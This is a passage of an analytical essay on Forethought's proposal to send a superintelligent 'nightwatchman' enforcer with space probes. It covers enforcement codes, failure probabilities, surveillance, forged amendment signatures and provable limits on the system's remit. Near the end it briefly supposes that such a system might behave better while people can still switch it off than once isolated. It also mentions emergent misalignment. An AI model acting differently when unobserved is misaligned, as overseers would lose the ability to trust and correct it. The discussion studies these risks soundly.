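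A dishonest owner would want an auditor that reports accurately on everything except one hidden simulation. To rule that out, the neighbours would have to check the factory that built the auditor, and then the factory that built that factory. This would be easiest while everyone was still in the solar system. Even a perfect auditor only provides information, so someone in the owner's galaxy would still have to act on it.

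### Sending the enforcer along

In August 2026 Forethought proposed that space probes carry an enforcement system. AI 2040's space supplement mentions the idea in one sentence, suggesting that probes could carry a "nightwatchman" to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Nozick used the term for a state that only protects property, enforces contracts and defends its citizens against attack. Forethought's nightwatchman is a superintelligent system that would enforce a short universal code in every inhabited star system. Settlers would have to respect property rights, and they could not create suffering on an astronomical scale or do anything that might destroy the universe. They would otherwise govern themselves.

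Mara's probe could leave the solar system only with a nightwatchman aboard. Forethought admits that this rule is stricter than necessary, since slow probes that cannot copy themselves pose no threat. But no one knows exactly how capable a probe must be to be dangerous, and a nightwatchman sent later might be too weak to take control. If a colony's industry doubles every year, a nightwatchman that arrives ten years late will face industry about 1,000 times its original size.

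After it arrives, the nightwatchman has to keep a decisive advantage over everyone else in the star system. It would monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligences, and make sure that each new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. Its strength would have to grow too, because a growing colony would soon outmatch a fixed arsenal. It would therefore need a continuing share of the colony's energy and materials, which amounts to a small tax even if the code never mentions one.

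The nightwatchman would also check every probe that the colony wanted to launch, and block any that lacked a copy of the nightwatchman or broke whatever limits people had set on wasteful racing. Each colony would therefore spread the code to its own colonies without orders from Earth.

With a local enforcer in place, Earl and Andy could make their bargain binding by asking the nightwatchmen to monitor it. Andy's nightwatchman would force him to run the copies he had promised. The delay before enforcement would fall from millions of years to perhaps a few days, so even a very impatient trader would have no reason to cheat. Forethought tentatively suggests that the nightwatchman might also collect taxes for shared goods.

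Finally, the nightwatchmen would accept changes to their rules from legitimate authorities. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, or researchers discovered a new way to destroy the universe, every nightwatchman would receive a message. Forethought expects few warnings about newly discovered dangers, because scientists would probably have identified the physical dangers before the first probe left.

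### Guarding the first launch

The proposal depends on someone stopping unaccompanied probes in the solar system, which is harder if the probes are small. Accelerating a 30-gram replicator, as imagined by Armstrong and Sandberg, to 80 per cent of light speed takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ joules. A large power station generates that much in three weeks, although losses and the fuel for slowing down would add a good deal. A single secret launch might therefore be quite easy to hide. Everyone would notice the launch of a 500-ton replicator at the same speed, because it would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about 50 years.

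*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an earlier essay by an AI alignment researcher, describes a system that could do this job. The researcher imagines the United States and China racing to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), and suggests that they jointly build one whose main task is to keep the peace. It would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and rival superintelligences, but leave ordinary crime to national police. The two governments would first agree on its duties in writing, then check that its developers had trained it on that text and added no secret instructions.

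This system would also block premature claims to space. The essay compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gave up its part of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. The powers of that time could not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away. Everyone today would ignore England's claim if it existed only on paper, and one reader therefore thought the rule unnecessary. But the claim would be much harder to ignore if England had backed it with self-replicating probes.

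If China and the United States could not agree on one system, each could build its own. The Chinese system might monitor the United States and its allies while the American one monitored everyone else. That would reassure both governments more than trusting a single system, but they would still need a way to settle disputes between the two. For example, one system might try to stop an invasion of Taiwan while the other tried to prevent it from intervening.

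### One flaw in every copy

Forethought uses "100 per cent reliability" to mean that the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future should be far below one. With 2 × 10²¹ stars to watch, keeping that number below 0.01 would require each nightwatchman to have a lifetime chance of failure below 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

Random breakdowns are the easier problem. Suppose each nightwatchman runs on 12 separate computers, any one of which can repair the others within a year, and each computer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in a given year. If breakdowns are independent, the probability that all 12 fail in the same year is 10⁻³⁶. Over 10 billion years, the probability that this ever happens is about 10⁻²⁶.

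Extra computers do not protect against a design mistake, because they all share it. Forethought regards this as one of the proposal's most important drawbacks, because all the nightwatchmen might have the same bug, and each would be the strongest power in its star system. People could use different designs that enforce the same code, but using more designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. The table assumes that each design has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw and that flaws in different designs are independent.

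| Arrangement | If a flaw ruins only the galaxies that use the design | If a flaw lets one colony destroy everything |
|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 0.1% chance of losing every galaxy | 0.1% chance of losing every galaxy |
| 100 designs, each in its own galaxies | 9.5% chance of losing at least 1% of galaxies | 9.5% chance of losing every galaxy |
| Three designs on each probe, deciding by majority | 0.0003% chance of losing every galaxy | 0.0003% chance of losing every galaxy |

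Using a different nightwatchman design in each galaxy would protect well against one becoming a local tyrant, but poorly against vacuum decay. Putting several designs on each probe would protect against both risks. The earlier essay suggests a similar division, in which one system decides what to do, another checks that the decision is within its powers, and a third carries it out.

The last row is probably too optimistic, because independent designers tend to make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of the same program and ran a million tests on each. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nightwatchmen from a single civilisation, trained on the same records of human thought, could easily share a misunderstanding of their task.

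### What the nightwatchman has to watch

Forethought accepts that surveillance would probably need to be extensive. The nightwatchman must detect attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or stop it from interfering, so it might need to monitor every large industrial facility. Some people would value a future under such a system less, however it used the information.

Forethought hopes that monitoring can leave private individuals alone, and would watch some activities more closely than others. Little is lost if a few people evade their taxes, but monitoring for projects that could cause vacuum decay has to be nearly perfect. Monitoring can be that strict and still leave individuals alone if dangerous projects need huge machines. However, creating the smallest bubble of a new vacuum might take less than a kilojoule of energy, and nobody knows how large the apparatus would have to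 be.

The ban on suffering leads to closer surveillance, because the nightwatchman has to examine what Mara's computers are running to find out whether they contain minds in agony. If her settlers are digital, their thoughts run on the same kind of computer, so checking every computer lets the nightwatchman read every settler's thoughts too.

A reader of the earlier essay pointed out that an AI inspector could search a whole house, report only whether it had found a weapon, and lose its memory of the rest. A human inspector who came across an embarrassing letter could not forget it. Another reader replied that people have good reason to distrust anyone who promises to search only for weapons, because once the searches are routine, whoever controls them can use them for other purposes. Forethought shares this fear about today's governments, which can use their tools for finding terrorists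 to find dissidents too.

Its other answer is that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies have lost contact. That will take more than 100 billion years, but on some theories of cosmology the vast majority of lives could come after that. Civilisations might also save most of their energy for use after the switch-off, which would leave even fewer people under surveillance. This may do little for people who live before then. The switch-off would also remove the strongest power in each star system all at once. Settlers who had never needed defences against one another would have to build them in advance, while being watched by a nightwatchman whose job is to prevent anyone from challenging it.

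### Changing the code later

A code that is too broad or too narrow would be a disaster if nobody could change it, but if a code is easy to change, the wrong people may change it.

Forethought replies that people should settle on a final code, if there is one, only after careful reflection, and that the alternatives lock in more. It compares the nightwatchman with filling the universe with hedonium, which would end diversity, and with a sovereign AI that makes every important decision, which would end freedom. The nightwatchman compares well with both, but the more relevant alternative is launching no nightwatchman. That would also lock something in, because early settlers could hold their galaxies indefinitely, but it would leave billions of separate societies free to change their own laws, a freedom that a universal code would restrict.

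A code that protects property rights also makes the original division harder to change. A reader of the earlier essay observed that countries now negotiate knowing that war is possible. If a nightwatchman forbids war, every negotiation starts from what each side already holds. On Earth that might mean present borders and property, but nobody has agreed on a starting point for unclaimed space. If a thousand people receive most of the galaxies, a nightwatchman that enforces their titles will protect them from everyone else for as long as it runs. It could enforce equal shares, a tax or the decisions of an assembly just as reliably.

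The earlier essay proposes making its night-watchman's duties hard to amend by requiring a consensus of the world's major powers. It advises against naming those powers in the text, because the United States and China might then keep a veto long after hardly anyone lived there. For unclear cases, a panel of people or AIs could interpret the rules, or the system could predict what such a panel would decide.

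Most settlers in other galaxies also could not vote on amendments, because only about 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies could ever send a message back to Earth. People in the other 18 billion could receive new rules from Earth and be governed by them, but could not reply. Drafters could let each region of space amend its own rules on less dangerous matters, and keep only the ban on universal disasters in common.

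A nightwatchman would also need a way to recognise a genuine amendment. The natural method is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. But whoever stole that key, or took over the assembly that held it, could rewrite the law in every galaxy within range. The nightwatchmen could wait before obeying, so that a warning about a forged message had time to arrive, or they could require signatures from several distant regions. Both precautions would also delay genuine amendments.

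*How to make the future better* recommends that ordinary laws expire automatically. This would be reckless for the ban on causing vacuum decay, because a war on Earth or a lost message could let the ban lapse by accident. Automatic expiry might suit the more debatable parts of the code, such as taxes or detailed definitions of suffering.

### Whether anyone could prove that its powers are narrow

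Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable security and a precisely specified remit, but says it would probably oppose its own nightwatchman proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

Engineers can already prove such things about small programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years. Advanced AI should make such proofs far less work, but they will not catch errors in the specification itself.

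Drafters could probably write a precise specification for launches: nothing above a certain mass may leave the star system above a certain speed without a copy of the nightwatchman. Nobody can yet write one for suffering, because people do not agree on which computations suffer or how much is too much. Contracts raise a similar problem, since Andy's nightwatchman would have to judge whether a simulated person is similar enough to Earl. The parts of the code that need the most judgement are therefore the hardest to prove anything about. Forethought's condition, if applied strictly, might lead to a nightwatchman that guards borders and laboratories but does not protect the victims of Mara's simulation.

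One way to keep the remit narrow is to avoid building a single general AI. In a comment that Forethought quotes as an earlier version of the idea, Avi Parrack suggests that enforcement could come from a collection of narrow programs, highly intelligent systems that people can prove safe, or a mixture. Narrow programs could inspect departing probes, and a more intelligent system with no control over weapons could examine hard cases.

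Readers of the earlier essay raised doubts that also apply here. One reader thought that a world authority with a monopoly on force was alarmingly close to global tyranny, and preferred several night-watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to the one they liked. That would limit abuse on Earth, but a lenient territory that allowed dangerous experiments would put the others at risk. Another reader pointed to emergent misalignment, in which training an AI model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere. If the effects of training spread this way, even a well-trained night-watchman would probably have political opinions that nobody asked for. A third reader doubted that simple rules without loopholes could cover disputes as complicated as those in international politics.

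People could test some of this before anyone leaves. A reader of the nightwatchman proposal suggested increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and checking what went wrong after each step. Going from humanity's present power use to the full output of the Sun would take 13 or 14 steps, on Ord's figures. While people could still repair or replace the nightwatchmen, each step would show how they handled richer and more powerful owners. The trials could not reproduce millions of years of isolation, and a system might behave better while people could still switch it off than it would in Andromeda.
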